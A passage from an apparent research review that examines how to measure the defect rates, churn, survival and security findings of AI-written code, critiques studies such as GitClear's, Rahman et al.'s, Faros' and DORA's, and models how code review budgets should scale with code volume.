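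More people and automated tools were also looking for vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that FIRST, an international association of security response teams, raised its forecast of disclosures for the year mainly because AI tools had become good at finding flaws. Popular programs attract more of this searching, and OpenClaw alone accounted for about a quarter of the 74 cases.

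### What a vulnerability rate would need

Dividing 78 by 46,831 gives 0.17%, but Zhao argues that this low figure doesn't show that AI code is safe. Claude Code alone writes more than 4% of public commits on GitHub, he notes, and AI code would have to be "orders of magnitude safer" than human code for the count of 78 to be complete. Hidden AI code does lower the figure, as he says, but so does the choice of denominator. The last row below rests on an invented assumption, that one in ten of the traceable vulnerabilities is in code written since May 2025.

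| AI-linked cases as a share of... | Number of advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All advisories | 46,831 | 0.17% |
| Advisories with a known fix | about 11,200 | 0.7% |
| Those with a known fix and recently written code | about 1,100 | 7% |

Many vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 are in code that people wrote years before agents existed, and counting them lowers AI's share of the total regardless of the quality of its code. If only vulnerabilities in recent code were counted, the same 78 cases could make up a larger share of them than Claude Code's 4% share of commits.

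Even then, a comparison would need AI's share of the code in projects that receive advisories, not the 4% figure, because most public commits go to small projects that nobody examines for vulnerabilities. Counts of AI commits are also very uncertain. Zhao put Claude Code's total on GitHub at over 15 million, while Khosravani and Mockus identified about 1.7 million up to April 2026. A rate per commit would differ almost ninefold depending on which total a researcher used.

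To calculate a usable rate, researchers would start with a fixed set of projects and all the code added to them during a fixed period. They would trace every vulnerability later found in that code, allowing the same time for faults to surface after each change. They would then divide the number of AI-linked vulnerabilities by the amount of AI-written code, and the number of others by the amount of human-written code. The Radar already traces some vulnerabilities to commits without AI signatures, so it has the beginnings of a human comparison group. It would still need to count the code in those projects that never caused a vulnerability and estimate how much of the unsigned code came from AI.

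## Code churn and how long AI-written code survives

Bug tracing and vulnerability records cover only faults that somebody recognised. Researchers can also look for problems by counting every change to recently written code, whatever the reason. If AI code often passes review but turns out not to fit the project, people should end up rewriting it sooner than human code.

### GitClear's two-week window

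GitClear, which sells software for measuring programmers' work, published the earliest reports on AI and code churn. Its chief executive, Harding (2024), defined churn as the share of lines reverted or updated less than two weeks after they were written. Harding analysed 153 million changed lines and projected that churn would double between 2021 and 2024.

The reports also track duplicated and moved code. Programmers often move code to let several parts of a program share it, so GitClear treats a fall in moved lines as a decline in reuse. Its *2025 AI Assistant Code Quality Report* (2025) found more duplication, more churn and fewer moved lines. Its *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* gives some of the figures. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) describes the latest edition of the report, which GitClear produced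 with the toolmaker GitKraken.

| Edition | Data | Churn | Duplicated code | Moved code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 153 million changed lines, 2020–2023 | Projected to double from 2021 to 2024 | Rising share of changes | Falling share of changes |
| 2025 | 211 million changed lines | Up | From 8% to 18% of changes | From 25% to under 10% of changes |
| 2026 | 623 million code changes, 2023–2026 | Up "only somewhat", according to Harding | Up 81% | Down 70% |

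The 2026 edition also found 74% fewer changes to code that nobody had touched for a year, and 47% more code that hides errors, such as the catch-all handlers that were common in Liu and colleagues' data. The data in the 2026 edition begin in 2023, two years after Copilot's preview, although LeadDev describes the starting point as "pre-AI".

### What a trend across all code can show

These reports compare one year with another, so they can show that programming has changed but not that AI-written lines are worse than human ones. LeadDev reports that AI assisted a quarter of the commits in the 2026 data. Suppose that the 81% is a rise in the rate of duplication, that all commits are the same size, and that the other three quarters still have the old rate, which the equation sets at 1. The rate D in AI-assisted commits would then be:

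```
0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × D = 1.81
D = 4.24
```

AI-assisted commits would need over four times as much duplication as other commits to account for the whole rise. If they were also 2.8 times as large as the others, like the median AI-assisted commit in Robbes and colleagues' data, that ratio would fall to 2.7. Either ratio is possible, but unlabelled AI code and changes in how everyone works could also account for part of the rise.

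Another problem with churn is that it depends on how often people commit. An agent that commits every attempt at a function produces a lot of churn, while a programmer who makes the same rewrites before committing produces none. Writing more new code can also make edits look more hurried. Bowley notes in *Gitclear’s latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact* that only 20% of the lines modified in 2024 were more than a month old, but a team that writes more new code will make more of its edits to recent lines.

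An early change to code is not always a repair. A programmer might add a search page on Monday, then move its buttons on Thursday after showing it to colleagues. GitClear counts this change as churn, just as it would count a fix for a crash.

*AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) came closer to a direct comparison by linking 2,172 developer-weeks of work to records of AI use from Cursor, Copilot and Claude Code. GitClear reports that heavy AI users produced four to ten times as much durable code as non-users and nine times as much churn, so their rate of churn could be higher or lower than that of non-users. If a non-user writes 100 durable lines and 10 lines of churn, the churn rate is 9%. A heavy user with 90 lines of churn would have a rate of 18% with 400 durable lines, or 8% with 1,000. The heavy users may also have been better programmers to begin with, as the title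 suggests.

### How survival analysis works

A two-week window misses any change made after day 14. Survival analysis, a method best known from medical research, instead measures how long each line lasts before someone first changes or deletes it. Many lines are still unchanged when the study ends, and statisticians call these lines censored because the time of their first change is unknown.

The example below follows ten lines of code. Three were merged 50 days before the study ended and had not changed by then, so they drop out of the calculation at an age of 50 days.

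| Days since merging | Unchanged lines still in the study | Lines changed that day | Lines that drop out unchanged | Estimated share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8/10 = 80% |
| 30 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 80% × 6/8 = 60% |
| 50 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 60% |
| 90 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |

Each step multiplies the previous share by the proportion of remaining lines that survived that day. Plotting the last column against time gives a Kaplan-Meier curve. Counting the three late lines as survivors would give 50% at day 90, which is too high because nobody observed them for that long. Leaving them out would give 2/7, or 29%, which ignores that they lasted at least 50 days.

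To compare agent code with human code, researchers often use a Cox model. It can give each repository its own normal pace of change, which statisticians call stratifying by repository:

```
h_r(t) = h_0r(t) × exp(b × x)
```

Here h_r(t) is the hazard, the rate at which people change the remaining unchanged lines in repository r at age t. For human code, x is 0 and the hazard is h_0r(t). For agent code, x is 1, which multiplies the hazard by exp(b), the hazard ratio. If people change 10 of every 1,000 remaining human lines on a given day, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means they change 8 of every 1,000 remaining agent lines. In a project that rewrites its code five times as fast, the figures would be 50 and 40, but the ratio would be the same, so an agent doesn't look bad merely because busy projects use it. A repository with only agent code or only human code adds nothing to the comparison.

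The model assumes the ratio is the same at every age. If it isn't, the single published figure is an average over the whole period.

### Agent and human lines in the same projects

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, used this model to test whether agent code is "disposable", meaning that projects merge it quickly and soon rewrite it. The revised version of the study, which first came out in January 2026, covers 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories in the AIDev collection. The pull requests date from before August 2025, and the researchers followed every line until the end of that year, at least five months.

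A few huge pull requests contain much of this code, so Rahman and colleagues gave every pull request the same total weight. In their invented example, one human pull request adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add 10 lines each, which nobody changes. The share of code changed is 91% if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does.

| Written by | Pull requests | Lines changed by the end | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
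|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 1,467 | 28.0% | 0.83 (0.75–0.93) |
| Copilot | 489 | 22.5% | 0.75 (0.59–0.94) |
| Codex | 491 | 24.4% | 0.69 (0.57–0.84) |
| Cursor | 44 | 35.0% | 1.81 (0.91–3.60) |
| Claude Code | 31 | 30.5% | 1.66 (0.81–3.41) |
| Devin | 412 | 38.0% | 0.96 (0.82–1.11) |
| People | 1,327 | 34.5% | 1 |

Agent lines overall lasted longer than human lines in the same repositories, mainly because of Copilot and Codex. People changed a smaller share of Claude Code's lines than of human lines overall, but Claude Code's hazard ratio is above 1 because the statistical model compares its code only with human code in the same projects and adjusts for the size of the pull request. With only 31 Claude Code pull requests, this estimate is too uncertain to interpret.

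The agents' advantage appeared only after the first two weeks. The hazard ratio for agent code relative to human code was 1.01 during those weeks, 0.85 from then until day 90, and 0.65 afterwards. Within GitClear's two-week window, people or agents changed 9.6% of human lines, 12.0% of Devin's, and 8.3% of those from the other four agents, which work under closer supervision. These figures don't support the idea that projects quickly discard agent code, although Devin's early rate was slightly higher than the human rate.

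The longer survival may not be due to better code. Agents wrote more of their code in files that people rarely change, and adjusting for each file's history moved the overall ratio from 0.83 to 0.88. The supervised agents' pull requests were also newer, with a median merge date in June instead of April. Comparing code only within the same repository and month gave these agents a ratio of 0.96, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.24. Few repositories had both kinds of code in the same month, so this comparison neither confirms nor rules out an advantage. When each line counted once, the overall difference was no longer statistically significant.

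### How measurement choices change the verdict

Other researchers had reached different conclusions about similar code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, a reanalysis from November, investigated whether their methods could explain this. They varied nine choices:

- how to follow a line through later commits
- which files to include
- whether to count lines, blocks of lines or pull requests
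- what counts as a change
- how to classify a change's purpose
- whether to compare code within or across repositories
- how to calculate uncertainty
- how long to follow the code
- how to identify who changed it

The first row below gives the result of tracking every line, counting each one once and comparing code across all 215 repositories. The other rows show how the result changes with a different choice. An asterisk marks a ratio whose 95% interval excludes 1.

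| Choice | Supervised agents | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Include third-party and automatically generated files | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Count each pull request once | 0.72* | 1.19 |
| Count each block of added lines once | 0.83 | 1.56* |
| Count only changes to the code's structure | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Compare within repositories | 0.81 | 1.06 |
| Use only pull requests with eight months of follow-up | Too few | 1.70 |
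| Sample at most 20 files per pull request and 100 lines per file | 0.67* | 1.29 |
| Use that sample, but follow lines by their line number | 0.77* | 0.99 |

Much of the variation in Devin's column comes from one pull request, which added 36,537 lines to the project pdfme. Those lines make up 42% of all Devin's lines in the study, and people changed only 4.8% of the lines in that pull request. Removing it raises the ratio from 0.90 to 1.42. Counting pull requests or blocks instead of lines reduces its influence. Requiring eight months of follow-up happens to exclude it, but the longer follow-up itself made almost no difference.

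Including third-party and generated files raised the share of human lines changed from 25.0% to 46.5%, making human code look short-lived. Human pull requests contributed 96% of the lines that Rahman and colleagues identified as third-party or generated, and projects replace such files wholesale when they rebuild their software.

Tracking code by line number records changes that never happened. If someone inserts a line at the top of a file, every line below it gets a new number, and the tracker counts them all as changed. In a hand check of 300 lines, only 36% of the changes this method reported were real, compared with 99% for a method that follows a line when it moves.

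Even real changes can be trivial. One commit in the lingo.dev project restyled 128 of Devin's lines to satisfy an automatic style check. All 128 register as changes in an ordinary count, but only 17 altered the code's structure.

### How certain the results are

How uncertainty was calculated mattered most for Devin, whose estimate was 0.90. Allowing for the similarity of lines in the same repository gives an interval of 0.43–1.89, which is compatible with a large difference in either direction. Treating every line as independent narrows the interval to 0.88–0.91, which overstates the evidence that Devin's code lasts longer. A single commit can change hundreds of lines, so the study's 644,177 lines contain far less information than that many independent observations.

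Rahman and colleagues then combined the choices into 88 analyses, 44 for the supervised agents and 44 for Devin, using the wider intervals.

| Result | Supervised agents | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Agent code lasts longer | 24 | 1 |
| No clear difference | 19 | 40 |
| People change agent code sooner | 1 | 3 |

The 88 analyses reuse the same code, so their results aren't independent. To find out how many clear results chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the agent and human labels 500 times and repeated every analysis. The shuffled labels rarely gave as many results in the supervised agents' favour as the real labels did (p = 0.008, both within and across repositories). Devin's three results in the other direction were no more than chance would produce.

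The finding that code from supervised agents survives longer therefore held up, but it depends heavily on Copilot. When each line was counted once, only Copilot's code differed clearly from human code in the same repositories, with a ratio of 0.65. Cursor's ratio fell from 1.81 in the first study to 0.38, with an interval from 0.15 to 3.70, so neither ratio is reliable evidence about Cursor.

No analysis within repositories found a clear difference between how long Devin's code and human code lasted, but only 31 repositories contained both. The comparison could reliably detect a difference only if people changed Devin's lines at less than a third or more than three times the rate for human-written lines, so the lack of a clear difference is not evidence that the two last equally long.

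The researchers also applied the methods of five other published studies to their own data. Popescu and colleagues, for example, had found that human-written lines outlast those of every agent they covered. When the researchers applied that study's method, they found the same pattern for Claude Code and Devin across repositories, but not within them.

These findings cover only code that projects had accepted, written by agents from the first seven months of 2025. Newer agents may do better or worse.

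### Why people change the code

Survival isn't evidence of quality unless the reason for each change is known, since code can last because it works or because nobody uses it. *Will It Survive?* sorted commits by keywords in their messages and classed 35.6% of the commits that changed agent code as bug fixes, compared with 32.5% for human code. Early on, the keyword "auth", meant to identify security work, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line in agents' commits. Matching parts of words in this way made security and testing work look much more common in changes to agent code.

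The reanalysis replaced the keywords with three language models and checked both methods against 618 commits that a person had labelled. Agreement with those labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.38 for the keywords and about 0.70 for the models, close to the 0.68 between two people. The keyword method had misclassified the restyling commit in lingo.dev as a bug fix because its message began with "fix".

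After correction for the models' errors, bug fixes made up 25% of the commits that changed the supervised agents' code, 26% of those that changed Devin's and 23% of those that changed people's, with overlapping intervals. The commits labelled by hand showed a larger gap, with 28% for the supervised agents and 21% for people. But the models' labels showed no such gap in the 4,155 commits not labelled by hand, so it may be due to sampling error.

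The choice of classifier can also reverse a result. Xia and Miller found that agent code received bug fixes at 1.49 times the human rate. Rahman and colleagues used a similar method on their own data and got a ratio of 0.68 with a keyword classifier and 1.37 with language models as the classifier, but neither ratio was statistically significant.

Some early changes are ordinary iteration. When Devin changed its own merged code, it typically did so within three days. Of 20 such commits the researchers examined, 14 continued the original work, either by extending the same feature or fix or by moving on to the next item in a series. But people made 88% of the commits that later modified agent code.

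### More edits to a few pieces of code

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, by Mao and colleagues, seems to point the other way. It found little difference in follow-up work within seven days of a commit, but over 30 and 90 days, AI-involved commits had more later edits, by more people, and were slightly more likely to need a follow-up fix. The averages were low, which suggests that a small number of commits needed repeated work.

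AI code can survive longer than human code and still need more edits, because survival analysis stops at the first edit. Suppose people later edit 20 of 100 AI changes five times each, and 30 of 100 human changes twice each. The AI changes have a higher survival rate, 80% compared with 70%, but also more edits, 100 compared with 60. A team with this pattern would save more work by finding the few changes that need repeated edits than by reviewing all AI code more heavily.

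The two studies also cover different AI code, since Mao's came mostly from chatbots and Rahman's came from agents. Mao's human code dates from quiet periods in each project, so it may attract fewer edits, which could explain part of the gap.

### Does AI code contain more duplication?

Mao and colleagues found that duplicated lines made up 14.3% of AI code and 27.6% of human code. Nearly all the difference came from copies in separate files. This seems to directly contradict GitClear's claim that AI increases duplication.

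GitClear measures duplication in all new code from year to year, while Mao and colleagues compare labelled AI code with older human code. Duplication could rise across the industry even if AI code had less of it than human code, for instance if people began copying more code themselves. Mao's result is still a reason not to blame the rise on AI-written code without comparing it with human code.

Mao's method may also miss the kind of duplication that worries GitClear. The researchers note that their human sample could contain more copies because it has up to two pieces for each AI piece. They repeated the analysis with one human piece per AI piece and still found more duplication in human code. But their concern about sample size suggests that they searched for copies within each sample, not throughout each project. Such a search would miss an AI function that repeated an existing human function.

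Reworded copies are even harder to count. Harding told LeadDev that the pain comes from having "five different implementations of the same thing that are similar yet different". GitClear counts repeated runs of at least five lines, so it would also miss many of these. A model that writes a reworded copy of an existing function could add to a team's maintenance work while lowering its measured duplication.

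## What happens to projects and companies that adopt AI coding

Comparisons of AI-written and human-written lines can miss some of AI's effects on a project. If a model doubles the amount of code reviewers have to read, more faults may get through in human code too. Some researchers therefore compare whole projects or companies before and after they adopt AI. This method doesn't require knowing who wrote each line, but researchers have to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed at the same time.

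### Difference-in-differences

Economists often handle this problem with difference-in-differences, which uses similar projects that did not adopt a tool to estimate what would have happened to the adopters without it. The numbers below are invented.

| Scanner warnings | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopted the tool | 200 | 290 | +90 |
| Similar projects that did not | 150 | 180 | +30 |

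The projects that adopted the tool gained 90 warnings and the other projects gained 30, so its estimated effect is 90 − 30 = 60 extra warnings. A simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect as 90.

The two groups can start at different levels. The method assumes only that both would have changed by the same amount without the tool, so warnings in the adopting projects would also have risen by 30. If warnings had instead risen by the same percentage (20%), the adopting projects would have reached 240 without the tool, and the estimated effect would fall to 50.

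Researchers can check whether projects that adopted AI and those that didn't followed similar trends before adoption, but not whether those trends would have stayed similar without AI. For example, a team might adopt an AI tool because it is about to start a large rewrite. The number of warnings in its code would then have risen faster than in similar projects even without AI.

### Cursor in open-source projects

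*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor. The researchers dated each project's adoption by its first commit of a settings file, such as `.cursorrules`, that holds instructions for Cursor. Most of these dates fell between August 2024 and March 2025. The comparison group was 1,380 projects with no such file, matched on main language, age and recent activity.

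Projects adopted Cursor in different months, so the researchers could not use a simple table like the one above. They fitted a statistical model to all the months when projects were not using Cursor, used it to predict each adopting project's figures without Cursor, and averaged the differences between the actual and predicted figures.

Projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but this gain in speed had disappeared after two months. Warnings from the scanner SonarQube rose by 30% and stayed high. Code complexity, a score of how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42% and also stayed high. Code duplication did not change significantly.

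The rises in warnings and complexity depend on the statistical method. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Method | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | +30% (+18% to +44%) | +42% (+27% to +57%) |
| Older regression method | +18% (+9% to +29%) | +26% (+15% to +38%) |
| Separate estimate for each month's adopters | −10% (−30% to +14%) | −4% (−23% to +20%) |

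The older method can be biased because it sometimes compares new adopters with projects that have already adopted Cursor. The third method avoids that problem and shows no clear rise in either measure. He and colleagues suggest that it lacked the statistical power to detect one, since many of the monthly groups had fewer than 100 projects. Low power would explain wide intervals, but not why these intervals end well below the main estimates of 30% and 42%. The researchers also note that the third method adjusts only for how projects differed before adoption, while the other two also adjust for later changes. They advise caution about the quality results, but all three methods show that Cursor increased the number of lines added.

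### More warnings or just more code?

A project with more code will usually have more warnings, even if the code is no worse, so He et al. also used a model that adjusts for codebase size. In that model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings (−1%, interval −7% to +6%), so most of the extra warnings seem to come from having more code. Complexity was still 9% higher (interval 3% to 16%).

The paper lists code size among the controls in both models, and the second model, which produced the 9%, also holds the previous month's complexity constant. The 9% is therefore an effect within one month, not simply what remains of the 42% after removing the effect of size. This effect could build up over time. If half of each month's increase carried over to the next, it would eventually reach about 19%.

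He and colleagues call the remaining complexity strong evidence that code written with Cursor is inherently more complex than human code. Their data don't allow a direct comparison of the two, because a settings file doesn't show which commits AI wrote. The comparison projects could also have used other AI tools, as 382 of the adopting projects apparently did. The study therefore estimates the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary programming practice in 2024 and 2025, which already included some AI.

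Complexity can slow later work, but probably not enough to explain why the gain in speed vanished. According to the published coefficients, a 42% rise in complexity would reduce the lines added in the next month by about 22%. Complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel Cursor's benefit. He et al. suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. This fits their finding that the gain persisted in months when developers were still editing Cursor's settings files.

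This study comes closest to a causal estimate of how a coding agent affects a whole project's code quality, but it measures scanner warnings and complexity rather than whether the programs failed more often.

### Apiiro's tenfold rise in security findings

The difference between more faults and worse code also matters for a widely repeated claim by the security company Apiiro. Its *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that developers using AI made three to four times as many commits as their colleagues and produced ten times as many security findings. TechRadar's *AI is creating code faster* presents both figures as a comparison between AI users and their peers.

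The three- to fourfold figure compares developers who use AI with developers who don't. The tenfold figure compares two dates. By June 2025, AI-generated code was adding more than 10,000 findings a month, ten times as many as in December 2024. Dividing ten by three or four therefore doesn't give the number of findings per commit relative to human code.

The total could have risen tenfold without any change in the code's quality. If the number of developers using AI grew from 100 in December to 1,000 in June, and each added ten findings a month, the monthly total would rise from 1,000 to 10,000. Apiiro does not give a rate per line that would rule this out.

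The number of companies in the data is also unclear. Apiiro describes tens of thousands of repositories and several thousand developers "across Fortune 50 enterprises", but SiliconANGLE's *Apiiro report finds AI code assistants increase developer speed* (2025) describes one Fortune 20 company with more than 7,000 developers and 62,000 repositories. If that is correct, the rise may largely reflect how quickly one company adopted Copilot, and 10,000 findings a month would average fewer than two per developer.

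Apiiro's results are more mixed when broken down by type of fault. Syntax errors in AI-written code fell by 76% and logic bugs by more than 60%, but design flaws rose by 153% and ways for users to gain permissions they shouldn't have rose by 322%. Both increases are well below the tenfold rise in total findings, so if the figures cover the same period, some other type of finding must have grown more than tenfold.

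One of Apiiro's examples shows why the more serious faults are hard to catch. An AI-driven pull request changed how several services check a user's permissions but did not update another service that depended on them. Login checks failed there without warning, which could have exposed internal parts of the system. To catch the fault, a reviewer would have needed to know about a service that did not appear in the pull request. Apiiro sells a tool for finding such problems, so it benefits from the alarming headline.

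### Bugs and incidents in Faros' data

Faros, which sells software for analysing engineering work, has data on what happens after release. *The Acceleration Whiplash* (Faros, 2026) covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams over the two years to March 2026. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. *The AI code quality mirage* (Faros, 2026) gives results from a later 12-month dataset.

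| Change with greater AI use | Two years to March 2026 | Later 12-month dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% | +43.9% |
| Average size of pull requests | +51.3% | +71.8% |
| Bugs per changed line (calculated) | −15% | −16% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% | +14.5% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% | +125.4% |
| Pull requests merged without review | +31.3% | +76.3% |

An incident is a failure in software in use, such as an outage. The figures for bugs per changed line come from dividing the rise in bugs per pull request by the rise in pull request size. They are rough because Faros may not have measured both rises in the same teams, but they suggest that larger pull requests could explain the whole rise in bugs per pull request. Faros says it has not yet tested this.

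The 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request in the first report does not fit the report's other figures. Monthly incidents rose by only 57.9%, so the number of pull requests would have to have fallen by more than half, but the number merged per developer rose by 16.2%. If the number of developers stayed constant, incidents per pull request would have risen by about 36%. The figures for bugs are much more consistent. Bugs per developer rose by 54%, which implies a 33% rise per pull request, close to the published 28.7%.

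Averaging percentage changes across teams could produce this kind of mismatch. Suppose one team's merged pull requests fall from 100 a month to 10 and another's rise from 100 to 200, while each team has the same number of incidents as before. Incidents per pull request rise by 900% in the first team and fall by 50% in the second, so the average change is a 425% rise. But the two teams together merged 210 pull requests a month instead of 200, with the same total number of incidents.

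In the report, the ratio of incidents to merged pull requests also more than tripled. The report calls this the probability of an incident from each merged pull request, but Faros' *AI Engineering the Acceleration Whiplash* explains that it is a ratio, since one pull request can lead to several incidents and some incidents have other causes.

The later rise of 14.5% is easier to reconcile with the other figures. Together with the 125.4% rise in monthly incidents, it implies the number of pull requests roughly doubled. Faros interprets the smaller rise as a sign that the quality of individual changes has stabilised. That may be true, but the later dataset could also have a higher starting point, because teams were already using more AI when it began. In that case, quality would still be getting worse, but more slowly.

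All of these results are correlations. Faros compares each team with its own past, which removes stable differences between teams, but it has no comparison group of similar teams that didn't adopt AI. Other changes during the same two years, such as a product launch or the loss of experienced staff, could therefore have affected the results. The first report also includes only measures with a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so it would leave out measures that AI didn't affect.

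### What surveys say about stability

DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, surveyed nearly 5,000 people in the software industry about how well their teams deliver software for its *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). It asked what percentage of changes cause a problem for users that needs a fix, which DORA calls the change failure rate, and what percentage of releases were unplanned and made to fix a bug that users had noticed. DORA treats a high rate of either as a sign of unstable delivery.

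After adjusting for people's traits, environments and processes, DORA found that those who used more AI tended to report more instability, but also greater personal effectiveness (quoted in RedMonk, 2025). Encore's *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026) notes that DORA found a similar problem in 2024, when a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2% fall in stability. AI adoption was also associated with slightly slower delivery that year, but with faster delivery in 2025.

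These are also correlations, and they rely on respondents' estimates of their own failure rates. About 38% said that more than 16% of their changes failed, while 36% said fewer than 8% did. The answers came in wide bands, so a team whose failure rate rose from 9% to 15% would have given the same answer both times. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the report measures effects in standard deviations, which show how people compare with one another. Readers therefore can't convert the 2025 result into a number of extra failures.

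According to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026), the model in DORA's 2026 report on the return on investment from AI has the change failure rate rising from 5% to 6% after adoption. That is a much smaller increase than Faros' headline figure, which would turn a 5% rate into 17%. The DORA report also gives increases of 242% in incidents per pull request and nearly 60% in monthly incidents. These match Faros' figures almost exactly, so they are probably the same data and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

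DORA and Faros disagree about whether good engineering practices protect a company. DORA argues that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses. Faros found the same deterioration in companies with and without strong practices, and argues that surveys pick up such problems late. CircleCI's *2026 State of Software Delivery Report* fits DORA's view better. CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for other companies, reports that a small group of teams now releases software faster and more reliably than ever, but most teams have more failures when they merge new code into the project and take longer to recover. Some of those failures may be useful, since they stop faulty code from reaching users.

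Managers view AI code much more favourably. In a New Relic survey of 200 technology leaders, described by Faros, 94% rated AI-generated code as better than human code at the point of review. Yet 78% said that incidents had increased, and 62% said that their teams often released AI code without checking it line by line. Faros concludes that the code only looks good. But the code could still be better, because a company that makes many more changes can have more incidents even if each change is safer. The 94% figure is weak evidence either way, because it measures leaders' opinions rather than how often the code fails.

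### Handling twice as many changes

InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the number of code changes Spotify merges each month more than doubled with AI-assisted development. To keep the number of failures from rising, Spotify would have to more than halve the share of changes that fail. It reviewed its quality controls and changed its testing, its monitoring of running software, its automated maintenance and its capacity for rollbacks, which return a program to an earlier version when a new one fails. Faster rollbacks shorten the time users are exposed to each defect, but they don't lower the defect rate.

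## Setting review budgets from defect rates

Users will meet more faults if a team merges more code, writes worse code or checks it less carefully. A simple formula connects the three:

```
Escaped defects = V × d × (1 − r)
```

V is the amount of code in thousands of lines (KLOC), d is the number of defects per KLOC before any checks, and r is the share of those defects that reviewers, tests and scanners catch before release. A team that writes 10 KLOC a month with 10 defects per KLOC and catches 60% of them releases 40 defects a month.

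Now suppose that AI writes all the code and the volume triples, which is a realistic increase. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) reports that the number of lines in a typical human-submitted change at Meta grew by 105.9% in a year, and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%. Together, these increases amount to about 3.1 times as much code per developer.

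| Defects per KLOC in AI code, relative to human code | Monthly escapes if r stays at 60% | r needed to keep escapes at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times, like Mao and colleagues' scanner alerts | 89 | 82% |
| The same | 120 | 87% |
| 1.5 times | 180 | 91% |

If the volume of code triples and review misses the same share of defects, more than twice as many defects get past review, even if AI code is clearly better than human code. To keep that number from rising, the team can miss only 13% of defects, down from 40%, assuming AI and human code have the same defect rate. Using the disputed estimates of AI's defect rate instead only moves the 13% to between 9% and 18%.

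The extra code presumably adds useful features, though, so a team might reasonably accept more escaped defects in return. To decide how many, it has to compare the cost of an escaped defect with the cost of preventing one.

### Review hours for a single change

For a change of fixed size, the total cost of review and escaped defects is roughly:

```
cost = D × c × e^(−k × h) + w × h
```

D is the expected number of defects in the change, c is the cost of each one that escapes, h is the hours of review, and w is the cost of a reviewer's hour. The catch rate k describes how quickly review finds defects. Each hour removes the same fraction of those that remain, so returns diminish. Review should stop when another moment of it costs as much as it saves:

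```
k × D × c × e^(−k × h) = w
h* = (1/k) × ln(k × D × c / w)
```

If k × D × c is less than w, even the first minutes of review cost more than they save.

In an invented example, a 200-line change has one expected defect, an escaped defect costs $1,000, a reviewer costs $100 an hour, and k is 1.2. The best review time is ln(12) / 1.2, or 2.07 hours, and a review of that length catches 92% of defects.

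Doubling D adds (ln 2)/k hours to the best review time, or 35 minutes here. AI code would need 20 more minutes of review than human code if it had 1.5 times as many defects, and 15 fewer if it had 0.74 times as many. The adjustments are small because the best stopping point always leaves w/(k × c) expected defects, however many there were at the start.

The review hours a team needs depend much more on the number of changes than on the defect density of those changes. If a team that catches 60% of defects spreads the same review hours over three times as many changes, its catch rate falls to 26% and the number of missed defects rises 5.5-fold. To keep the number of missed defects constant, the team would need 6.6 times its original hours if AI code has the same defect density as human code, 5.6 times if the density is 0.74 times that of human code, and 7.9 times if it is 1.5 times.

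The model's weakest assumption is that all defects are equally easy to find. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had an AI reviewer read 110 defective Python functions eight times each. A single reading caught 10.7% of them on average. If every defect had the same chance of being caught in each reading, eight readings would have caught 60%, but they caught 30.0%. Extra hours reviewing the same change therefore probably find fewer defects than the formula predicts.

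The formula also doesn't account for the time a reviewer needs to understand a change before finding anything, or for fatigue. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) gives two hours as the usual limit for a code inspection. An average escape cost can also mislead if most escapes cost almost nothing but one in a thousand exposes every customer's data.

### How fast people find defects

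The k of 1.2 comes from *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (Nichols, 2020), which analysed time and defect logs from 35 industrial projects. At an avionics organisation, colleagues inspected about 214 lines an hour and found 68% of the defects present, which implies a k of about 1.2 for a 200-line change. At a business software organisation, colleagues inspected only 64 lines an hour but found 63%, which implies a k of 0.32. With that value, the budget for the example change would be 3.6 hours of review, which would still catch only 69% of defects. A team that uses a k from another organisation's data could therefore badly misjudge how much review it needs.

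Reviewers who read faster miss more errors in each file, but they may find just as many per hour. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* describes an older study in which inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines at 150 lines an hour and in 0.8% at 750. Multiplying these figures gives about six errors an hour at both speeds. A team with a large backlog could therefore find about as many errors by reading all of it quickly as by spending the same time on a fifth of it.

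Ordinary code review is much lighter than formal inspection. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) notes that formal inspections at IBM in the 1970s found 82% of a product's known defects. By contrast, *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should replace human inspection, cites research at Microsoft concluding that modern reviews rarely catch deep logic errors.

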